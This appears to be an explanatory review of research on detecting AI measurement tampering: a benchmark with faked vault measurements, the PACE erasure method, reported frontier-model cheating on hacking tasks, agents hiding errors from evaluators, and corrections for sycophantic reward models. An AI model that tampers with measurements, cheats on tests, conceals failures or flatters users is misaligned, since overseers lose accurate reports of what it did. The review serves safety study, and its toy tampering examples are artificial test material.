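| Text properties | MPT 7B | 5,313 | 25% | 9% |
| Function correctness | CodeGen 2B | 113,560 | 10% | 11% |

The number after each model name is its parameter count, so the largest model has 7 billion parameters. The text properties dataset has only about 100 fakes in its training data. The test set for the stories has roughly 90 fakes and 110 real positives, so scores on it are noisy.

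### One program by hand

In one of the paper's vault programs, the protector's code does three things:

1. It replaces the shine check with one that always reports a diamond's shine.
2. It puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list.
3. It replaces the vault's printed description with a fixed text that includes "Diamond".

The robber's code then removes the last item in the list, which is the diamond. Only the rock remains, but all three measurements are positive, so the program is a fake positive.

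The table below shows what the measurements would be if the protector had done only some of this.

| Protector's actions | Shine | Hardness | Description | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Gone |
| Shine check replaced | Yes | No | No | Gone |
| Shine check replaced, rock added | Yes | Yes | No | Gone |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gone |

The measurements in the two middle rows contradict each other, which suggests that somebody tried to tamper with them and failed. One of the methods compared with PACE learns from such cases.

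A vault with a decoy in it can still contain the diamond. In another of the paper's examples, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber takes the last item, which is now the glass, and leaves the diamond. To tell the two programs apart, a model has to track the order of the items or use a pattern that happens to correlate with it.

In some programs the diamond is safe, but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. These programs make up half of what the templates generate for the training data. The researchers kept them there but left them out of the test. A diamond detector would accept such a program, while a tampering detector would reject it. Roger and colleagues think either detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper.

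### PACE step by step

PACE starts from a model that predicts measurements:

1. The researchers take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on both the trusted and untrusted sets. It learns to predict each measurement, and also whether all of them are positive. They then freeze its weights.
2. For each example x, they record the representation N(x) at the last position in the text, where the model predicts whether all the measurements are positive.
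3. They compute the mean difference d between the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive (U⁺) and the other untrusted examples (U⁻).
4. They project this direction out of every representation.
5. They train a linear probe on the edited representations of the trusted examples, again to predict whether all the measurements are positive. In the trusted set this is the same as predicting whether the outcome is good.

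As formulas, steps 3 and 4 are

d = E[N(x) | x in U⁺] − E[N(x) | x in U⁻]

π(z) = z − (z · n)n, where n = d / ‖d‖

Removing the mean difference between the two groups makes their means equal, which removing a trained classifier's direction generally doesn't do. Roger and colleagues tried removing a classifier's direction, and it didn't work.

The second premise of the argument for erasure is that developers can locate the representation of belief. Step 1 makes this premise much easier to meet, because the researchers trained the model to predict the measurements at a position they chose and so knew where to look. An ordinary language model may contain information about what an engineer would believe, but nobody has arranged for it to appear at a known place.

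### The rival methods

The simplest baselines involve no erasure. Developers can fine-tune the whole model on the trusted set, or use the measurement predictor's confidence that all the measurements are positive. The confidence score works if the model is less sure about fakes than about real positives. A third baseline freezes the measurement predictor and trains a probe on top of it with trusted data. This is PACE without steps 3 and 4, so comparing the two shows what erasure contributes.

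Roger and colleagues also tested three other techniques:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a linear probe to separate the trusted set from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other. The hope is that a fake positive will resemble the failed attempts.
- Dirtiness probing trains a linear probe to separate good-looking trusted examples from good-looking untrusted ones. Since real and fake positives in the untrusted set get the same label, this works only if the fakes look stranger to the model.
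- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict individual measurements on all the data, but leaves good-looking untrusted examples out when it trains the prediction that all of them are positive. Since that prediction never has to account for a successful fake, it may come to depend on the true outcome.

To set a ceiling, the researchers trained a probe on the true labels. Developers couldn't do this in practice, but it shows how much information about the truth a linear probe can find in the representation.

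### Results on the vault

Probing for evidence of tampering (0.93), dirtiness probing (0.91), PACE and exclusion fine-tuning (0.89) all beat the simple baselines on the vault. Roger and colleagues describe the two probing techniques as the best there. PACE had a higher average than exclusion fine-tuning, so its score was about 0.9.

Roger and colleagues write in the results section that no technique comes close to the ceiling set by the probe trained on true labels, but in their summary of the datasets they write that all four do. Because an AUROC can't exceed 1, a technique that scores 0.93 is at most 0.07 below the ceiling.

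A gap of that size can still matter. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.93, a threshold that rejects 95% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real positives. Developers also have to set the threshold without true labels. For the two best probes, Roger and colleagues did this by fitting two bell curves to the unlabeled scores. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

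PACE had a higher average than exclusion fine-tuning but was less consistent across the eight versions of the dataset. As the earlier formula would suggest, it beat the dirtiness and evidence probes only when fakes were common. Those two probes stayed accurate at every proportion of fakes the researchers tried. Roger and colleagues therefore suggest combining PACE with probing for evidence of tampering.

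The probes scored similarly on familiar actions and on hard actions that were missing from the training data. This is encouraging because a new attack probably won't match anything in the training set. But scores also hardly changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and common words in the templates, with random letters. The models apparently relied little on what they had already learned about code, and may have used patterns in the templates instead. If so, success on the vault is weak evidence that erasure would reveal a more capable model's understanding of a situation.

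### Results on the other datasets

The generated stories provide the clearest evidence that erasure can help. A probe trained on trusted data without erasure scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real positives. PACE clearly beat the simple baselines on these stories.

A score below 0.5 means the probe learned a feature from the trusted stories that predicts the opposite outcome in the untrusted ones. For example, it might have learned that confident plans succeed, but plans to deceive an auditor may sound even more confident. Roger and colleagues don't identify the feature. PACE was still somewhat worse than probing for evidence of tampering, and both did far worse than the probe trained on true labels, which was nearly perfect. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly.

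On text properties, Roger and colleagues name only the dirtiness and evidence probes as better than both chance and the baselines. On function correctness, the simple baselines did better than PACE and all the other techniques.

These failures may have little to do with erasure. The models predicted measurements with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.97 on the vault and the stories, and between 0.75 and 0.84 on the other two datasets. Even a probe trained on true labels did badly on function correctness, and Roger and colleagues consider this the main reason for the low scores. If a small model can't tell whether a function is correct, an edit can't reveal the answer. Even so, PACE did not succeed on the dataset that most resembles ordinary code review.

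### A later run

Few researchers seem to have used the benchmark. Some time after its release, a reviewer was disappointed that only two papers had cited it. But *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports new experiments on the vault and the stories.

Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted labels, and it uses no erasure. It finds the untrusted examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, then trains the two to disagree more confidently on those examples. One classifier should end up predicting the measurements and the other the truth. The researchers can tell which is which because tampering creates only one kind of disagreement, where the measurements look good but the outcome is bad.

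Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method on both datasets, scoring 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the vault and did well on the stories, although it never used the measurements in the untrusted set.

Daniels and colleagues report that method's original scores as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from random variation in training the measurement predictor, but they don't rule out something more substantial. They warn against comparing their results directly with the earlier ones. If random variation can change a score by 0.1, Roger and colleagues' ranking of the techniques on the stories is also uncertain.

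### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other hidden facts

Roger and colleagues argue that when developers have more than one measurement, tampering has structure that other hidden knowledge may lack. They don't claim that the techniques would reveal all of a model's knowledge.

Part of the argument is that failed tampering often leaves evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the footage won't match. An AI that honestly guards the diamond may also fail, but then both cameras will probably show an empty pedestal. A model that predicts measurements might therefore represent even successful tampering as something that could have gone visibly wrong.

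The other part is why the measurements agree. In a real positive, they agree because the diamond is there, as in trusted examples, while in a fake positive they agree because someone made them agree. Suppose an observer understands how the model predicts measurements on trusted programs, and then examines how it predicts the first measurement on a new program. If the positive is real, the observer would recognize the step where the model infers that the diamond is present, and would expect the other measurements to be positive too. If it is fake, the first prediction would have an unfamiliar cause, so the observer couldn't predict the other measurements.

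This assumes that the model works out whether the diamond is present once and uses the answer for every measurement. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that it may compute things quite differently on untrusted examples. They tried to use this shared computation in exclusion fine-tuning, but the result on the vault doesn't support the explanation, because a simpler version that left out the training on individual measurements for good-looking untrusted examples scored 0.90, about the same as the full method's 0.89.

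The idea that failed tampering leaves evidence has problems too. Some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. And if an outsider attacks the cameras but the AI successfully defends them, the failed attack could also leave evidence, even though the outcome is good.

Probing for evidence of tampering stopped working when the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would contradict each other and whether there would be signs of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, not whether tampering had occurred. This is a version of the human-approval shortcut, in which the probe predicts what a person will notice. Training a whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering worked much better, with some versions reaching 0.90 to 0.95.

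### Doubts about the definition

The reviewer who counted the citations also found the distinction between measurement tampering and specification gaming too blurry. Specification gaming is any behavior that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. If tampering is one kind of specification gaming, it is unclear how it differs from other kinds, or what makes the measurements "robust and redundant". The benchmark's developers have conceded part of this objection, acknowledging that they have no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has the right structure.

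The reviewer also doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks that people want AI to do. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic. In their example, an AI runs a power plant, and the likely failures are concrete and show up quickly. The AI might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or hack the meters. Roger and colleagues expect such outcomes to be easy to measure, but they agree that some work is harder to measure. If people can recognize good alignment research only once a whole problem is solved, no set of short-term measurements would show whether an AI is doing it well.

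The disagreement is therefore largely about how many important tasks resemble the power plant. For tasks that don't, PACE would have no reliable measurement to erase.

### Measurements and human belief

The information that PACE removes represents something different in each dataset. In the vault dataset it represents the output of three print statements, and in function correctness it represents a set of test results, so neither example involves anyone's actual beliefs.

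The measurements in the stories come closer to human belief, since each is positive only if the auditor would see enough profit and nothing suspicious. All of them being positive is therefore close to the auditor believing that the AI met its target, and PACE improved on the baselines there. But GPT-4 predicted both the auditor's findings and the true outcome. The experiment therefore shows that a smaller model's representations can partly separate two of GPT-4's judgements about a story, but not that they can separate a person's belief from a fact that no person knows.

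Human beliefs also go wrong without any tampering. An engineer who never checks for integer overflow will approve a faulty program even if nobody tried to fool her. Her mistake leaves no contradictory measurements, and the program needn't contain anything that resembles an attack. Likewise, in function correctness, a function that passes only some of its tests is usually just wrong, so a probe can't learn about deception from it.

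The benchmark's developers drew a similar distinction when they compared their work with weak-to-strong generalization, OpenAI researchers' term for training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Those labels can be wrong for any reason, including honest mistakes. Tampering detection is a special case in which the supervisor's measurements would be good enough without tampering.

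The two approaches also rely on different properties of the model. One of OpenAI's methods rewards the strong model for being confident as well as for matching the labels. This could help if the truth is more prominent inside the model than the supervisor's opinion. The benchmark's developers objected that the opposite seems very likely in models trained on human text, or trained to predict measurements that are often wrong. They think tampering detection is more likely to succeed because it relies on more specific structure, though it covers fewer cases.

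Erasing what humans would believe falls between the two. PACE requires only labels for how a case looks and enough fakes to separate appearance from truth, so developers could also apply it to an engineer's honest mistakes, where the arguments for expecting tampering to look different inside a model wouldn't apply.

### What happens when an AI trains against the detector

The researchers wrote the vault's attacks and prompted GPT-4 to invent the ones in the stories, so no AI actually tampered with anything to produce these datasets. They also used models so small that asking them for the truth wouldn't solve the problem. Asking GPT-4 would have trivially worked on the stories, since its answers were the true labels. Roger and colleagues expect asking the model to fail in the cases that matter most, where it can extract more from the data than people can and may answer with what people would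 think.

Current agents break rules without a researcher scripting each violation. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks that required them to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. AISI counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. Many of these shortcuts may not involve tampering with a measurement, but they suggest that developers no longer need to invent all their examples of misbehavior.

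Asking the agents afterwards didn't reliably catch cheating. AISI reports that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules. A detector that uses a model's internal representations could still help in such cases, because it doesn't depend on the model's own account.

The harder test would be to train an agent with rewards that depend on the detector. Roger and colleagues left this for future work. In an online discussion, one of the benchmark's developers hoped that tampering would look clearly different inside the AI, so that a fixed detector would be enough. The developer also expected human raters with plenty of measurements to handle borderline cases without catastrophic mistakes. A commenter replied that the agent would probably still find actions that bring most of the benefits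 of tampering without counting as tampering.

Probing for evidence of tampering also needs examples with contradictory measurements, and an agent that learns during training to avoid leaving evidence will produce few of them. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could fine-tune a separate copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for contradictions and collect its failures in a safer environment.

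PACE doesn't need contradictory measurements, so it might hold up better at first, while successful fakes are still common. But the training is meant to eliminate fakes, and as they disappear, an edit fitted to new data would remove more of the truth. Developers would have to keep using older examples of tampering and hope that the agent's remaining tricks resemble them.

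## Reward models and the alternatives to erasure

Training an AI against a detector favors whatever the detector misses. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same problem. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and developers then train another model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

A truth probe learns from labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", while a reward model usually learns from comparisons. If an engineer compares programs A and B, the standard assumption is

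P(she prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r is the reward. If A's reward is 2 points higher, she picks A about 88% of the time. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine differences between rewards.

A reward model is also partly meant to predict approval, whereas a truth probe that predicts approval has failed. If the engineer prefers readable code, the company probably wants it too. Since her choices are the training labels, erasing everything that predicts them would leave the reward model with nothing to learn. Developers can only remove particular reasons for approval that they consider bad, such as an answer's length or its agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy get stronger after RLHF, perhaps because people prefer answers that affirm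 their own views.

### Rewarding a hidden failure

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves no trace in the log, but a successful one still appears.

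Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1. Trying to add CUDA as well brings the total to 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. Hiding the failure lowers the total to −5, because the evaluator would dislike the concealment.

When the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. To her, a hidden failure therefore looks better than an honest one, which she values at −4. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

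| After installing the drivers | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

When Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices in this setting, the resulting policy hid the errors. Honest logging would look better to the evaluator only if she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

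Too much suspicion leads to a different mistake. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and that the human evaluator suspects a hidden failure with 90% probability. Stopping is the best choice and is worth 1, but she estimates its value at −4.4. Training then selects an honest attempt, worth −2.5, because the logged error at least shows her that the agent hid nothing.

Lang and colleagues define two problems. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, a policy gives up real value in a way that makes her underestimate it less. They proved that if what happens fully determines what she sees, a policy that looks best to her but isn't best must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. Neither definition requires the agent to intend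 anything.

### Penalizing sycophancy

An early attempt to correct a reward model from the inside used a penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to tell sycophantic answers from other answers. They then subtracted the probe's score, S, from the reward:

new reward = R − λS

They chose λ so that, across different responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

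To test the method, the researchers asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems. Some prompts said the user really liked the poem, some said the user really disliked it, and some gave no opinion. For each prompt, the model wrote up to 32 responses and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the new one.

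This is a fairly easy test, because the language model that wrote the responses never trained on the new reward and so could not learn forms of flattery that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman also left the trade-off between control and performance to future work.

### Projecting biases out of a reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used projection instead of a penalty. In five reward models, they edited the representation just before the final step that turns it into a reward, so no later layers could rebuild what they removed. Like PACE, their method projects out the difference between two group averages.

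For length, the two groups were long and short correct solutions to the same school math problems. One recent reward model scored a short correct solution above an incorrect one 81.2% of the time, but a long correct solution only 56.2% of the time. After the projection, these figures were 81.9% and 75.5%. The model had apparently learned to penalize long answers, possibly because its developers had tried to prevent a bias toward them.

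The researchers also compared direct answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". Before the edit, adding this phrase to a correct answer made the models choose it over an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. After the edit, the penalty was close to zero. Removing the length, uncertainty and position directions together only lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models from 70.1% to 69.3%.

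The results were worse when the unwanted feature overlapped with a useful one. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred confidence level matched its own accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's preference for confident answers had apparently contained information about which answers were right. Removing only half of each direction left its correlation at 0.35.

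Agreement with users was harder still to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favored it 24% to 63% of the time. Projecting out a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They concluded that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals.

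A single direction may also miss some kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that different modes of sycophancy share one direction but differ in other, less prominent ones. In that study, an ordinary model's activations looked more like conflict avoidance than approval-seeking, so an edit aimed at approval-seeking might leave some of the model's usual behavior unchanged. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes separate reward terms for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence, so a model that ignored everything its users said would do well on the first and badly on the second.

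None of these experiments erased a representation of what the evaluator believes, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The agreement projection comes closest, but it targets an opinion a user states in the prompt, not one the model has to infer.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Removing one bad reason for approval leaves the others in place, and the policy can still exploit them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this by training a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for each token. They compared no penalty with a strong one, using four random seeds for each:

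| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for predicting correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the penalty worked.

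A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. The researchers looked at 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a conflict online and whom other users had judged at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. In the training experiment, though, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score from a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or removes something useful. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every example. The proof varies only the policy's starting point and keeps the reward model, the edit and the test set the same. Different starting points lead to different outcomes, but the test scores are identical because they don't depend on what the trained policy produces.

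A projection is especially likely to pass such a test. If developers remove the part of the reward that length linearly predicts on the test set, the remaining reward cannot depend linearly on length there. But training changes the kinds of answers the policy writes, so the dependence may return.

Developers therefore need to optimize against both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the results on several features. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to establish success. When they retested the length projection by picking the best of many responses, it helped with four of the five reward models and made the other worse. Even a thorough comparison covers only the features developers think to measure, so it can't rule out a shift to some other feature. The sixth premise of the argument for erasure raises the same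 issue, but here optimization pushes the policy toward any remaining shortcut.

### Modeling what the evaluator believes

Developers can keep the evaluator's belief and use it to interpret her feedback. If she praises a robot because she believes it grasped a ball, when its hand is only in front of the ball, her praise is evidence that she values grasping, not that she values what the robot actually did.

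Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turned this idea into a formal condition. They assume that the evaluator cares about a fixed list of features and gives each one a weight. Let w be the list of weights, λ(x) the features that a case x really has, and ε(o) the features she believes are present when she sees o. Then

true value of x = λ(x) · w

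her score for o = ε(o) · w

Developers know her scores and are assumed to know λ and ε, so they can solve for w. They can recover every true value if each possible λ(x) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o) that she forms about the cases she sees. If they have no other information about w, this condition is also necessary. Informally, she must sometimes believe, correctly or not, that each relevant feature is present, in enough different combinations to separate the features' effects.

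In one of their examples, the features are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. An evaluator reads four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a vulnerability, so her beliefs about that code are (0, 0, 0, 1). Since she never believes that a vulnerability is present, her scores can't be used to infer the weight of that feature in the reward, and they are consistent with a reward that favors vulnerabilities.

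Suppose there is a fifth piece of code whose vulnerability she does notice, so her beliefs about it are (1, 0, 0, 1). She scores the first piece 5 and this one −5 (both scores are invented). The weight for validity is then 5 and the weight for a vulnerability is −10. The two pieces have the same true features, so the developers, who know she missed the vulnerability in the first, can correct its score to −5.

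This recovers what she values, but not the facts. Knowing how much she dislikes vulnerabilities doesn't reveal which programs contain them. Lang and Forré suggest getting that information from a capable model's representations:

1. Make a version of the model that understands each case only as well as the evaluator does. Developers could show it only what she saw, tell it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier training checkpoint.
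2. Train a linear probe on this version's representations to predict her scores.
3. Apply the same probe to the capable model's representations of the full cases.

The proposal was untested when published, and its first step is the most speculative. If the limited version still represents a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, the probe will learn from her high score that vulnerabilities are harmless. Prompting may not prevent this. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a truth probe's output barely changed when a model played characters with false beliefs. Like McCarter's contest entry, the proposal in effect requires a good human simulator, but it uses the simulator to interpret feedback instead of to guide erasure.

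Small simulations give some support to taking the evaluator's limited view into account. Lang, Foote and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary training chose the wrong policy. It led to the best policy in three of them, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the setting from the table above, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her choices can't determine separate values for the two cases. Lang, Foote and colleagues also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values.

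### Describing the evaluator to the model

Evaluation-conditioned training, developed by Harris and colleagues, requires less mathematics. Developers label each training prompt with a description of who is judging the answer and how reliable that judgement is. After training, they use a label that describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned how its behavior should depend on the label and will extend the pattern to the new label.

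In the first test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labeled each article with its slant. They then asked the model for responses under a new "unbiased" label. Another AI model judged 64.8% of the pairs of responses on opposing sides of an issue to be even-handed. The figure was 49.8% when the training articles had no labels and 49.4% when the labels were randomly shuffled. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented only part of the loss of even-handedness caused by the slanted articles.

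In the second test, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model had to say whether it was correct. The training reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

The label gave the suggestibility as a percentage between 33% and 100%, and the researchers tested the model with a label of 0%. The false-positive rate, which measures endorsement of wrong answers, was 21.6% on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4%. The method worked well in six of nine training runs, but the model remained sycophantic in the other three.

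The arithmetic test is also easier than real oversight. When s is below 1, rejecting a wrong answer gets a higher reward than endorsing it, so about half of the training examples came from evaluators who rewarded the truth. The labels identified these evaluators, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. Without labels, endorsing and rejecting wrong answers were rewarded equally on average, because s averages 1. Neither condition resembles the case of an engineer whose mistakes go uncorrected throughout training.

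Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the labels may describe the evaluators badly. They reply that describing accurately how people give feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second is that the model may interpret a label as referring to the real process that produced its rewards, and ignore a description of an evaluator who doesn't exist. They expect the model to follow such descriptions to some extent, but they aren't sure. Even if it does, "a better evaluator" could mean a well-informed person who can still be fooled, and the model would then simulate that person.

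### Four ways to handle one blind spot

The approaches differ in what developers have to know about the evaluator and in what happens to her belief.

| Approach | What developers need | What it keeps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | Examples that separate her belief from the truth | Information that doesn't overlap with her belief | It removes truth too, or another shortcut replaces her belief |
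| Penalizing | Examples of the unwanted behavior and a suitable weight | All the information in the representation | It penalizes good behavior too, or the policy finds behavior that the probe misses |
| Modeling | What she believes in each case, including her mistakes | Her belief, as a way to interpret her scores | The belief model is wrong, or she never recognizes some problem |
| Conditioning | An accurate description of each evaluator | Her belief, tied to a label | The model ignores the new label or misinterprets it |

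If developers know that the engineer never checks for integer overflow, they have several good options. They can penalize overflows directly, or point out the overflow to her in a few programs and learn from her scores how much she dislikes it. They can also label her feedback "this reviewer doesn't check for overflow" and later ask for work that would satisfy a reviewer who does.

If nobody knows about the blind spot, the three alternatives mostly fail. The penalty has no examples, the belief model wrongly predicts that she would have noticed, and the label omits the fact that matters. Only erasure could still work without anyone identifying the mistake, because developers can fit the edit using only her verdicts. But those verdicts must include enough mistakes, and training the classifier still requires a trusted set.
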